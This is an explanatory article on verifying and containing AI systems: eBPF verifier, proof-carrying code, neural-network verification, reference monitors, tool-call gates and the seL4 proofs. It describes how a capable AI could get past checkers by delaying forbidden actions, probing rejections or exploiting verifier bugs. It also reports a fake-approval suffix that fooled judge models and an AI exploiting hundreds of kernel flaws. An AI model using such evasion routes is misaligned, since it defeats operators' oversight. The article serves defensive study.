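Linux has used a checker of this kind for years. Its eBPF system lets users add small programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for tasks such as handling network traffic. A faulty program in the kernel could corrupt the whole machine, so the checker, called the verifier, examines each program before the kernel loads it.

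The kernel's documentation page *eBPF verifier* describes two steps. First, the verifier checks how the program can jump between instructions, and rejects loops and unreachable instructions. Then it follows every possible path from the first instruction, simulating each instruction to track what the program's registers (its small, fast storage slots) could contain. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes the requirement more generally as bounded control flow, so that every program the verifier accepts finishes on every input. The verifier doesn't have to solve the halting problem, because it can reject any program that it can't show will halt.

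It also rejects programs for more ordinary reasons. Cai and colleagues give the example of a program that stores two records in 800 bytes of memory. The first record takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte u and takes up at most 800 − u bytes, so it ends at byte u + (800 − u) = 800 at the latest, and the program is safe.

The verifier keeps a separate range of possible values for each register. It computes that the second record's start and length are each between 0 and 800, but it doesn't track how the two are related. Adding the ranges gives an end point between 0 and 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program.

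This rejection results from the verifier's use of simple ranges, not from undecidability, since the algebra is easy. The verifier doesn't use more precise methods because they would take longer and add a lot of code to the kernel. That code would become part of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold.

### Programs that come with a proof

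A gatekeeper could avoid most of this work by making whoever wrote the program show that it is safe. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed such a scheme, called proof-carrying code, and in 1997 Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out its theory in more detail. It works like this:

1. The host, which will run the program, publishes a safety policy: a precise statement of what programs may do, with rules for proving that they comply.
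2. The producer writes a program and uses the policy to derive a logical formula from its code. If the formula is provable, the program is safe.
3. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof along with the program.
4. The host derives the formula again from the code it received, and checks that the proof is valid and proves that formula.
5. If so, the host runs the program without any further checks.

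The host doesn't need to trust the producer. If somebody tampers with the program or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe.

Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. They wrote the filters by hand in machine-level code, and the host checked each proof once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Necula reports that the filters ran about ten times faster than equivalent ones in the Berkeley Packet Filter system, which interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses while it ran.

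Checking a proof is mechanical, and Necula writes that a simple implementation of the core checker takes only a couple of pages of code. Producing the proof is much harder. For a program with loops, the producer has to find invariants, which are statements that stay true on every pass through a loop, and there's no general method for finding strong enough ones. The producer can make this easier by changing the program, for example by adding a check before each access to a list. Even so, Necula doubted that this way of producing proofs would work for programs of realistic size, and hoped that compilers could generate the proofs instead.

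In Pérez-Acle's terms, proof-carrying code admits exactly the programs that come with certificates. It still excludes infinitely many safe programs, but the host never has to search for a certificate. This arrangement could suit a contained AI system, because a system that can write complicated programs may also be able to prove things about them, and the proof checker can be much simpler than the system.

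Cai and colleagues describe two recent projects that apply the idea to eBPF. When the verifier can't show that a step is safe, it generates a formula stating that the program reaches that step and the safety check fails. Software outside the kernel then tries to prove that the formula can't be true, and the kernel checks the proof. For the program with two records, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Thousands of safe programs that the kernel used to reject can now run.

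### Checkers with bugs

In all of these results, soundness is a property of a method, and the code that implements the method can be wrong. The eBPF verifier, for example, saves time by skipping a path if it has already checked an equivalent one. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43009*, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, describes a bookkeeping error that could make the verifier treat paths as equivalent when they weren't, and so accept an unsafe program. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53081* describes another bug that made the verifier skip paths wrongly. Red Hat rated it moderate because its version of Linux lets only the administrator load eBPF programs. In August 2026, BellSoft's *CVE-2026-72111* described a bug that made the verifier combine a new range with out-of-date limits. The verifier could then record an exact value for a register that held a different value when the program ran.

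Nobody had proved the whole verifier sound by 2024, according to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), which calls such a proof an open research problem and a huge undertaking. *SafeBPF* (2024) adds that the verifier has no formal specification to prove it against, and that its code had more than doubled in size in four years. Researchers have made progress on parts of the verifier. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) improves how it multiplies numbers when only some of their digits are known, and Linux 6.18 includes the new method.

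Proof checkers can have bugs too. One of the two eBPF projects relies on a checker with about 5,000 lines of code, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. In some cases the checker accepted a proof step without checking that its conclusion followed. They showed that an attacker could use a forged proof to get the kernel to accept an unsafe program. They wrote a replacement, Keel, with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is impossible to satisfy. This guarantee still depends on whether the verifier produces the right formula, and on the compiler that turns Keel into machine code. Keel wouldn't help if the verifier wrongly skipped a path, because then there would be no formula to check.

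A checker can also work as intended and still allow harm if its definition of safety is too narrow. *Heimdall* (2026) lists nine classes of bug in eBPF programs that the verifier accepts. In the worst real example, a program leaked about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory to software outside the kernel for each file name it handled. The verifier could confirm that the copied data would fit in its destination, but it could not determine where the file name ended.

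### Random programs and hostile programs

Pérez-Acle also measured how often a simple test wrongly passes ordinary programs. The test runs a program for a fixed number of steps and passes it if nothing forbidden has happened. He generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and 1.6% of them were unsafe. The table shows how many of the unsafe programs the test passed.

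| Steps in the test | Unsafe programs that the test passed |
|---|---|
| 8 | from none of the shortest programs to 30.2% of the longest |
| 32 | 0.2% of the longest |
| 128 | none at any length |

These are shares of the unsafe programs only, so even the 8-step test was wrong about just one in 200 or so of all the longest programs. Random programs that do something forbidden usually do it early. Half of the unsafe programs did so within about six steps.

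Pérez-Acle tested the confidentiality rule by comparing what a program had published by a certain step in two runs. However long the test ran, it wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs. In the cases he analysed, the program published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run's output was always behind the other's.

The payroll results suggest that a 128-step test is good enough in practice for programs that nobody designed to beat it. Random programs aren't designed to delay a forbidden action, but a programmer can easily add a countdown before it. In Pérez-Acle's programming language, a countdown from 63 delays the action until step 129, one step after the test ends. A longer countdown would beat a longer test. Limiting how long programs can run would prevent this, but Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker would then need about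 as long as the limit in the worst case.

Pérez-Acle says his simulations don't estimate how deployed AI agents behave. A capable system trying to change payroll would choose programs to get past the checker, so the company could learn very little from the checker's record on millions of ordinary programs. The system could learn how the checker works by reading its published code or by submitting programs and seeing which ones the checker rejects.

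What the system could gain depends on whether the checker is sound. A fixed-length test is not, and a system that gets past it can write to payroll. If the checker is sound, the system can always write a harmless program, like q, that the checker fails to certify. Payroll is still safe, and the company loses nothing unless it needed that program. So the omission theorem limits how useful a sound checker can be, but an adversary can't use it to get a harmful program past one.

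The adversary would do better to look for places where the real checker isn't sound, such as the proof steps that nobody had programmed the kernel to check. AI systems are already good at this kind of search. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model found and exploited 948 distinct flaws in the Linux kernel, at about $1,280 each. Cai and colleagues found their 13 bugs while trying to describe the checker precisely enough to prove it correct, which suggests that attempting such a proof is useful to defenders even before they finish it.

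## Do the limits still bind on finite computers?

Rice's theorem and Turing's theorems are about programs that can use unlimited memory and run forever. They don't apply to the company's computer, because it has a fixed amount of memory. An algorithm can answer any yes-or-no question about what such a machine will do, but it may take far too long to be useful.

### Why a finite machine must repeat itself

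A machine is deterministic if its current state determines its next one. If the state of such a machine consists of m bits, there are 2<sup>m</sup> possible states. Within 2<sup>m</sup> steps the machine must either stop or return to a state it has already been in, and if it returns, it repeats the same cycle forever. We can therefore find out whether it ever writes to payroll by running it for 2<sup>m</sup> steps, because if it hasn't written by then, it never will. A machine that also receives emails or keystrokes takes more work to check, because one state can lead to several others, but the states and the transitions between them are still finite in number, so a computer can search them.

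Pérez-Acle did such a search for every deterministic model of a simple kind with three states. It settled all 2,744 cases without error, finding that 1,850 models obey the rule against a forbidden action and 894 break it.

This method quickly becomes impractical. A state of 300 bits, less than 38 characters of text, has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible values. A computer that checked 10<sup>18</sup> of them per second would need about 2 × 10<sup>72</sup> seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds old. An ordinary laptop has more than a hundred billion bits of memory.

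The checker's own memory is less of a problem, because it needs only about twice as much as the machine it checks. It can simulate an m-bit machine while counting its steps, and the counter takes about m more bits. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* argues instead that establishing a property of one computer takes a much bigger computer, which in turn needs a bigger one to check it, and so on. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is right about every m-bit program needs more than m bits itself, minus an amount that depends on the length of the checker's code, so it can't be much smaller than the programs it judges.

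The number of states also makes most programs look harder to check than they are. We can see that a program with no write command can't change payroll without visiting 2<sup>300</sup> states. The important question is whether some clever method could always avoid the long run.

### The program that does the opposite

If the company stops every program after T steps, the payroll rule becomes "does not write to payroll within T steps", which we can decide by running the program that long. The confidentiality rule takes two runs, one for each value of the secret, and the rule about answering requests takes one run per request if we fix the number of requests. So with a time limit all three rules are decidable, even those for which certificates could confirm neither compliance nor violation.

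A checker that reads programs would be most useful if it were faster than running them. Pérez-Acle's Theorem 3 shows that no checker can be both much faster and always right. Let D be a checker that receives a program and a limit T, and always correctly outputs whether the program is safe within that limit. We can build a program, d<sub>T</sub>, that does the following:

1. It reconstructs its own text.
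2. It runs D on that text, with the limit T.
3. If D outputs "safe", it writes to payroll. If D outputs "unsafe", it stops.

Suppose D finishes early enough for d<sub>T</sub> to act before step T. If the verdict is "safe", d<sub>T</sub> writes to payroll within the limit, so the verdict is wrong. If the verdict is "unsafe", d<sub>T</sub> never writes, so the verdict is also wrong. Since D is always right, it can't finish that early. A slow checker avoids the contradiction because d<sub>T</sub> reaches its limit while still waiting for the verdict. At that point d<sub>T</sub> hasn't written anything, so "safe" is correct.

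The minimum time D needs depends on how much slower it runs inside another program than by itself. If d<sub>T</sub> takes at most k steps to run each step of D, then D needs at least about T/k steps. With a limit T of a million steps and k = 10, that is about 100,000 steps. Because k doesn't depend on T, doubling the limit roughly doubles this minimum. The length of d<sub>T</sub> grows very little as the limit increases, because the program contains only D, some fixed instructions and the number T. A limit of 2<sup>300</sup> adds about 300 bits.

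Pérez-Acle built these programs for eight checkers, at eight step limits (T) from 8 to 1,024. The checker that simulated the program for all T steps was right every time and took T + 1 steps. The other seven were wrong every time. One of them simulated the program for T/2 steps, detected no forbidden action and approved the program, which performed the forbidden action at step T/2 + 3. Another searched the program's text for the forbidden command.

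The company could instead run each program in a sandbox for T steps and block any write to payroll, which also takes about T steps. So in the worst case, a pre-check that is always right can be at most a constant factor faster than the sandbox. A pre-check that is much faster on every program must sometimes be wrong or give no verdict. The eBPF verifier is consistent with this limit because it rejects many safe programs. The theorem also doesn't bound the average checking time.

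Pérez-Acle leaves open the possibility that the assistant could do the slow work itself and supply a short proof. If every program had a short, quickly checkable certificate showing whether it was safe within its limit, then the answers to every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time would have such certificates too. Complexity theorists have neither proved nor refuted that consequence.

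Pérez-Acle also applies the theorem to finite machines by setting T = 2<sup>m</sup>, which is long enough to settle the payroll rule for any m-bit program. An always-correct checker for this limit needs on the order of 2<sup>m</sup> steps on some program whose text is roughly m bits long. But that program has to run the checker inside itself, which may take far more than m bits of memory, so the result doesn't show that checking m-bit machines takes 2<sup>m</sup> steps. A fast method for m-bit machines exists if and only if P = PSPACE, which means that every problem a computer can solve in polynomial memory (growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) can also be solved in polynomial time. Almost all complexity theorists think P ≠ PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

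### Building from parts that halt

Engineers can avoid the worst case by restricting what they build. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, a 2024 preprint published in 2025, proposes starting with a finite set of components that provably have some property, and a finite set of operations that preserve it. Any system assembled this way also has the property, so engineers don't have to check each one, even though infinitely many are possible.

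The paper's main example is halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so the whole network does too, and it always produces an output. If the input has L bits, we could in principle test the network on all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs. But a 38-character message has more than 2<sup>300</sup> possible values, so the paper suggests a filter instead. A "judge" program checks each output, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a standard one that the judge is known to accept. Every output the system releases therefore passes the judge, whatever the network computes. The filter works only if the network halts, because otherwise there may be no output to check.

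The paper acknowledges that the main difficulty is writing the judge. For the company, it is easy to program a check that a command doesn't touch payroll, but hard to program a check that a message won't mislead the accountant.

Loops cause another problem. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it might never produce the token that ends the answer. Developers solve this by capping the number of tokens. But an AI agent calls the model repeatedly, and this outer loop may never end even if every call does. The judge may also approve each output without considering their combined effect. The paper proposes a counter for the whole system, or a built-in parameter that forces it into a final state after a fixed number of rounds. It suggests a limit of around 2<sup>80</sup> steps, with about 2<sup>5</sup> final states so that people can inspect them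 all. A computer that performs 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second would take two weeks to reach this limit, so testing many inputs could still be impossible.

Halting is also unusually easy to preserve. If two computations each finish, running one after the other finishes too. But secrecy can be lost when components are combined. One component might read the director's salary and pass it to a second, which can't read the salary file but publishes whatever it receives. Neither reveals the salary by itself, but together they do. To use this approach for secrecy, engineers would have to prove that each permitted way of joining components preserves it. The paper doesn't include such a proof.

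### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that restricting AI to finite, halting machines doesn't solve the problem. His argument uses a theorem that the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the statements in first-order logic that are true in every finite structure, and no others. First-order statements are built from relations between objects, using phrases such as "for every object" and "there is an object". A finite structure is a finite set of objects with some relations between them. For example, the objects could be moments in time and cells of a computer's memory, and the relations could record which symbol each cell contains at each moment.

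To see why, take any Turing machine M and write a statement that M starts in its initial setup, follows its rules at every step, and eventually halts. The statement is true in some finite structure exactly when M halts, because a run that halts uses only finitely many steps and cells. If M never halts, the statement is false in every finite structure, so its negation is true in all of them. An algorithm that listed every statement true in all finite structures would eventually list this negation, confirming that M never halts. As with certificates for the payroll rule, this would solve the halting problem.

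Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations, and that this "forecloses the finite-world escape". But the proof needs structures of every size, because M might halt after ten steps or after 10<sup>100</sup>. If we cap the size, only finitely many structures remain for a given list of relations, and an algorithm can examine them all. The company's computer has only one size. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can certify any single finite structure.

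He requires a guarantee for every size because an AI system that modifies itself might become any finite configuration. That reason holds only if nothing limits how much hardware the system can acquire, and a barrier that confines it to one computer is meant to set such a limit. Even without a limit, Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, allows proofs about particular designs, such as a proof that, on a computer of any size, a program with no write command won't change payroll records.

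His argument about cost is more persuasive. He notes that checking even a single finite structure can be PSPACE-hard in the worst case, or at least as hard as every problem that needs only a modest amount of memory. Assuming that P and PSPACE differ, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast. He also claims that this assumption rules out every method faster than exponential time, but it only rules out polynomial time. He compares the problem to chess, which is finite, so a computer could in principle work out the best move in each position, but there are about 10<sup>44</sup> positions, too many for any computer to examine. A verifier can still be sound and fast if it rejects some safe systems.

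### Proofs about neural networks

Neural networks are easier to verify than arbitrary programs because they have a regular structure. Many of them use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. If we knew which ReLUs received positive numbers, we could replace the network with a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. But a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2<sup>n</sup> combinations of positive and negative inputs to them.

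In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most researchers think there is none. We can see the difficulty by turning a logic puzzle into a network. Let the inputs a, b and c be 0 for false and 1 for true. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes

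1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

which equals 0 if a and b are false and c is true, and 1 otherwise. One such expression per clause, added together, tells us whether an input satisfies the entire puzzle. The network must also detect inputs between 0 and 1. For this it can use x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore solve all these puzzles quickly.

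The annual competition for such verifiers uses a hundred networks based on this idea, each with up to 100 variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes these and the other networks in the competition. The table gives some examples.

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
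| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's numerical code gets the correct label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice obeys a given rule for a whole range of flight situations |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays correct if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
| Image classifiers for 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label stays correct under small changes to the image |
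| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays correct if chosen pixels change slightly |

The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs each, and each ReLU has two cases, which gives 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, the same number as before and too many to check one by one. Verifiers commonly work out a range for the number that each ReLU receives instead, much as the eBPF verifier tracks ranges for registers. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, only one case remains for that ReLU. If the ranges are too wide to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. Verifying one of these networks originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per task.

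This method has been tested on six image classifiers trained to resist small changes to their inputs. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks and ran out of time on 2,994, or about 5%. One classifier labelled 83.54% of its test images correctly. For 66.04% of the test images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2/255. These guarantees are useful, but each one covers only small changes to a single image.

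Verifiers have bugs too, so the competition includes puzzles with known answers and networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A verifier loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a correct one. The program that came second was written over two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers. Rounding can change whether a counterexample counts if it is near the boundary of a property.

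The largest network in the competition, VGGNet-16, is far smaller than a modern language model. It also had the most parameters in the previous year's contest, which *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, over 1,200 times as many, and developers have built larger models since. The number of inputs also affects the difficulty. One benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, whereas the vision transformers have 3,072 inputs. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and those in the competition have just two or three layers because larger ones are so hard to verify.

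The sentence classifier is the closest of these examples to a chatbot. One version identifies questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and another identifies medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that classifies those lists. It checks that network over a box of possible values containing the lists for rewordings the researchers generated, but other rewordings could fall outside the box.

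The payroll rule is harder to express in this form because it covers everything the assistant might do over many rounds, including running programs it has written, rather than one output of a network for a small range of inputs. To prove the rule from the model's parameters, a verifier would have to cover every document and message the assistant could receive. The code that decides whether a program may open a file is much smaller than the model, and the company can check that code without knowing what the model will do.

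## Can a barrier hold without predicting the program inside it?

The company can stop its assistant from changing payroll without knowing what the assistant will do. A monitor placed between the assistant and the files only has to recognise a forbidden write when the assistant attempts one, which can be as simple as comparing two numbers. A checker that reads programs has to work out in advance whether a program will ever make a forbidden write, and no algorithm can do that correctly for every program.

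### A monitor on a small machine

Suppose a machine has 1,000 memory cells, numbered 0 to 999, and each can hold a whole number of any size. Programs may read every cell but may write only to cells 100 to 199. The payroll total is in cell 250. The only instruction that changes memory is write(a, v), which puts the value v in cell a.

Before each write, a monitor checks that a is between the limits 100 and 199, inclusive. If it is, the write goes ahead. Otherwise, the machine skips the instruction. The monitor's code and its two limits are in cells 0 to 99.

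We can prove that, whatever program runs, every cell outside 100 to 199 keeps its original value for ever. The proof is by induction on the number of steps:

1. After 0 steps, nothing has changed.
2. Suppose that after n steps every cell outside 100 to 199 still has its original value. Then the monitor and its limits are intact, because they are in cells 0 to 99, so the monitor works correctly at the next step.
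3. If that step isn't a write, it changes no cell. If it is a write to a cell from 100 to 199, it changes only that cell. If it is a write to any other cell, the monitor blocks it. So after n + 1 steps every cell outside the range still has its original value.

The claim therefore holds after any number of steps, even for programs that never stop. The proof does not depend on the program's purpose, length or author.

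The monitor also works against HaltHarm, the program that runs a Turing machine T and does something forbidden if T halts. Each cell can hold a number of any size, so HaltHarm can simulate any Turing machine in a hundred cells. Suppose its forbidden action is writing to cell 250. The monitor blocks the write if T halts, and HaltHarm never attempts it if T runs forever. Cell 250 keeps its value either way, so nobody has to find out whether T halts.

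### Why this doesn't contradict Rice's theorem

Without the monitor, some programs change cell 250 and others don't, and no algorithm can correctly tell which for every program. The monitor prevents any program from changing the cell. Rice's theorem applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack, and on the monitored machine every program has the property "never changes cell 250". An algorithm that outputs "safe" for every program is therefore always right.

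Other questions about the monitored programs are as hard as before. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will write 7 to cell 150. Nor can any algorithm always tell whether the monitor will ever have to block something. The company can be certain that payroll is safe without knowing what the assistant will put in the invoices.

This monitor is also an exact barrier for its rule, because a program that never attempts a forbidden write runs just as it would without the monitor. No checker that always finishes could be exact for the same rule. The result of Alfonseca and colleagues still stands because their control has to decide before the program runs. Their rule also forbids harm to humans, which nobody can write down as a range of memory cells.

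Checking a program before it runs does have one advantage over monitoring, which may interrupt the program halfway through its work. If a program deletes an invoice from cell 120 and then tries to save the new version in cell 220, the monitor blocks the save and the invoice is gone. A checker would have rejected the program before it deleted anything, so it can make sense to use both.

### Three requirements on a monitor

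In 1972 James Anderson, in a report for the US Air Force, described a component of this kind, which he called a reference monitor. He set three requirements:

- Every relevant action must go through the monitor.
- The monitored program must not be able to tamper with the monitor.
- The monitor must be small enough for people to analyse and test it thoroughly.

The small machine meets the first requirement because it has only one instruction that changes memory. The induction shows that it meets the second, and the third is easy to meet because the monitor makes only two comparisons.

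Real systems fail in each of these ways. The company might block the assistant from opening payroll but let it start a backup program that can overwrite any file, so some writes would bypass the monitor. The company might also keep the list of permitted files in the invoice folder, where the assistant can edit it. And its sandbox may rely on the whole Linux kernel, which is too large to analyse thoroughly.

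*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a reference monitor for tool calls, the requests through which an AI agent sends an email, queries a database or uses another outside system. When the agent makes a request, the monitor suspends it and computes the state that would result. If the policy allows that state, the tool runs. If not, the monitor discards the request and sends the agent an explanation so that it can try something else.

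### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that monitors that rely only on what a program has done so far can enforce only safety properties, such as the payroll rule.

Suppose a monitor stops a program after a finite record of actions. If the program could have continued without breaking the rule, the monitor may have stopped a compliant program. An exact monitor can therefore intervene only when every continuation would break the rule. For it to catch every violation as well, each violation must reach such a point after finitely many steps. A rule that meets this condition is called a safety property.

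"Answers every request eventually" fails this test because an answer could still come however long a customer has waited, so the monitor can never detect a violation. The company could instead require an answer within an hour. That is a safety property, since the monitor can detect a missed deadline, but a monitor that blocks actions still can't produce the answer. It would need a permitted action to substitute, such as sending the customer an apology.

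The second condition, which Schneider examined with Kevin Hamlen and Greg Morrisett in 2006, is that an algorithm must be able to recognise the violation. Suppose the company forbids the assistant to email anyone a program that would write to payroll if somebody ran it. This rule is a safety property, because the violation happens when the email is sent. But to enforce it exactly, the monitor would have to predict what an arbitrary program does, which is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable. The company could instead forbid emailing any program. A monitor can enforce that rule, but it would also block harmless programs.

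Secrecy causes a different problem. Noninterference requires that secret inputs not affect what an outside observer sees. If the assistant publishes a 0, nobody can tell from that alone whether it has leaked information about the director's salary. That depends on whether a different salary would have made it publish a 1. A violation is a difference between two runs, but a monitor has a record of only one.

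Monitors can enforce stricter rules that imply secrecy. For example, the company could forbid a program to publish anything after it has read the salary file. Two runs of the same deterministic program that differ only in the salary are identical until the program reads the file. After that, neither run publishes anything, so an outsider who has only the published text can't tell them apart. However, the monitor also blocks a program that reads the salary and then publishes today's date, which reveals nothing about the salary.

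### Gates on an agent's tool calls

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents whose actions are hard to undo. Ray studies a gate that receives each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. The gate must be sound, meaning that no sequence of actions it permits breaks the policy, and transparent, meaning that it never alters a sequence that complies.

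Ray's first theorem concerns gates that always get the facts right. Such a gate can enforce a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory can track which sequences of actions are still acceptable. This memory consists of a finite control program with a fixed number of registers, plus counters, such as one for each recipient of money. The gate follows the sequence of actions and blocks any action that would make the sequence unacceptable, as the monitor on the small machine does.

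Some monitors can enforce more policies by delaying actions. Take the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". A monitor that can delay a payment could hold it until the confirmation arrives and then release both. A gate like Ray's can't enforce this policy because it has to decide at once. If it allows the payment, it can't undo the payment if no confirmation comes. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that was about to confirm.

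Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules:

| Rule | What the gate needs |
|---|---|
| Transfers to one recipient must not exceed a daily cap | A running total for each recipient and a trusted clock |
| After the user revokes access, send nothing more | A record of whether the user has revoked access |
| Never email personal data to anyone who isn't on the approved list | A judgement about whether the text contains personal data |

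A gate can enforce the first two rules exactly, whatever the agent does. Enforcing the third requires a judge, typically another language model, which will sometimes be wrong. Ray's theorem therefore gives no guarantee for that rule, and the best available result is statistical.

Ray tested 23 such judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a test suite for agents. The instructions included 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals. He set each judge's threshold with a standard calibration method meant to limit the share of violations the judge missed. With a limit of 5%, the resulting thresholds made every judge block everything. This was partly because the sample was small. The method needs at least 19 violations to certify a 5% limit, and Ray calibrated on half of the 35. With a limit of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the harmless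 requests.

These figures are for attackers who don't try to fool the judge. When Ray added a 16-token suffix claiming that an administrator had already approved the request, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges he tested this way. Such a suffix wouldn't help against the daily cap, because the gate adds up the amounts without reading the agent's reasons.

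Ray also ran an agent on 949 tasks with and without a gate that used a small judge. Attacks succeeded 45 times without the gate and 4 times with it, but the gate blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. Blocking a call changes what the agent tries next, so nobody can work out a gate's real error rate from recordings of an agent that ran without one.

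Analysing the rules themselves can also be undecidable. A company might want to know whether a set of rules could ever block anything, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray shows that no algorithm can always answer this if the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can test whether a counter is zero, because two such counters can simulate any Turing machine. If each counter only goes up and the rules compare it only with fixed limits, an algorithm can answer the question, though it may take a long time. The daily cap and the revoked-access rule both meet this restriction.

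### The seL4 proofs

An operating system kernel is a natural place for a reference monitor, because programs can reach files, memory and devices only through it. Ordinary kernels are far too large to verify completely. seL4 is a microkernel, which keeps only the most basic functions in the kernel and runs everything else, including device drivers, as ordinary programs. Each program holds capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that authorise particular operations on particular objects, and the kernel refuses any operation the program has no capability for.

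Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4, says the kernel originally had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The original proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was about 200,000 lines long. The central result in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) is functional correctness, which means that the C code does what a mathematical specification of the kernel describes and nothing else. A flawed specification could still let one program overwrite another's memory, so the team also proved security theorems about the specification and carried them over to the code.

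The integrity theorem is the closest to the proof for the small machine. Suppose a policy defines what each component of the system may do to each other component, and the system is in a state where no component has more authority than the policy gives it. If the kernel handles one event on behalf of a component, every resulting change to the state is one that the policy authorises that component to make. Klein and colleagues write that this holds "no matter what code the untrusted component is running".

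By a second theorem, authority confinement, no component has more authority in s′ than p gives it, provided that p doesn't let components hand their authority to one another. The integrity theorem therefore applies again at the next step, and at every later step of the run. The small machine's guarantee likewise holds at every step because its program can't change the monitor's limits.

The noninterference theorem compares pairs of runs. Suppose two states match in everything that one component, P, can observe. If the policy lets the running component send information to P, the states must also match in everything the running component can observe. They may differ in every other way. After the kernel takes one step from each state, the resulting states still match in everything P can observe. Klein and colleagues extended this to any number of steps from a correctly configured starting state.

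The kernel avoids the limit on monitors because it doesn't have to recognise a leak in a single run. The team proved in advance that the kernel's design allows no leaks, at least within a model that contains no clock and few details of the hardware. They had to change the kernel to make this true. The original scheduler could use one component's activity to decide which component to run next, which could reveal that activity to others. They replaced it with a fixed rotation between components. They also had to require the system to switch off all interrupts except the timer's, so device drivers have to keep checking whether their devices need attention.

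Klein and colleagues counted the effort as follows:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proving that the C code matches the specification | 20.5, including 9 on general methods and tools |
| Proving integrity and authority confinement | 0.6 |
| Proving noninterference, including the changes to the kernel | 3.4 |
| Proving that the machine code matches the C code | 2 |

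Once the team had proved functional correctness, the security theorems took little work to prove because the team could reason about the short specification. Almost half of the work on noninterference went into removing choices that the specification had left open. If a specification allows a value to be either 0 or 1, code that satisfies it could set the value according to somebody's secret.

The team estimated that writing and verifying a similar new kernel would take 8 person-years. Maintaining the proofs is also a large job. seL4's *Fact Sheet* now gives their length as 1.3 million lines.

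The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009. People have found defects in the unverified boot code, in assumptions about the hardware and compiler, and in kernel versions that the proofs don't cover, such as the multicore kernel. This record comes from the project itself, but the contrast between the verified and unverified parts is good evidence that the proofs made a difference.

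### Verified isolation in a commercial cloud

Cloud providers run many customers' virtual machines on the same physical computer, and software called a hypervisor keeps them apart. In December 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a verified component for isolating virtual machines on servers with its Graviton5 processors. InfoQ (2026) reported in June that these servers had become generally available.

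The design follows Anderson's requirements closely. In the post *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, AWS vice-president Saidi writes that the engine is the only component that controls access to customers' data. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through a small set of calls to reach a virtual machine's memory, processor registers or devices, so a flaw elsewhere shouldn't expose one customer's memory to another. AWS kept the engine small so that people could audit and verify it.

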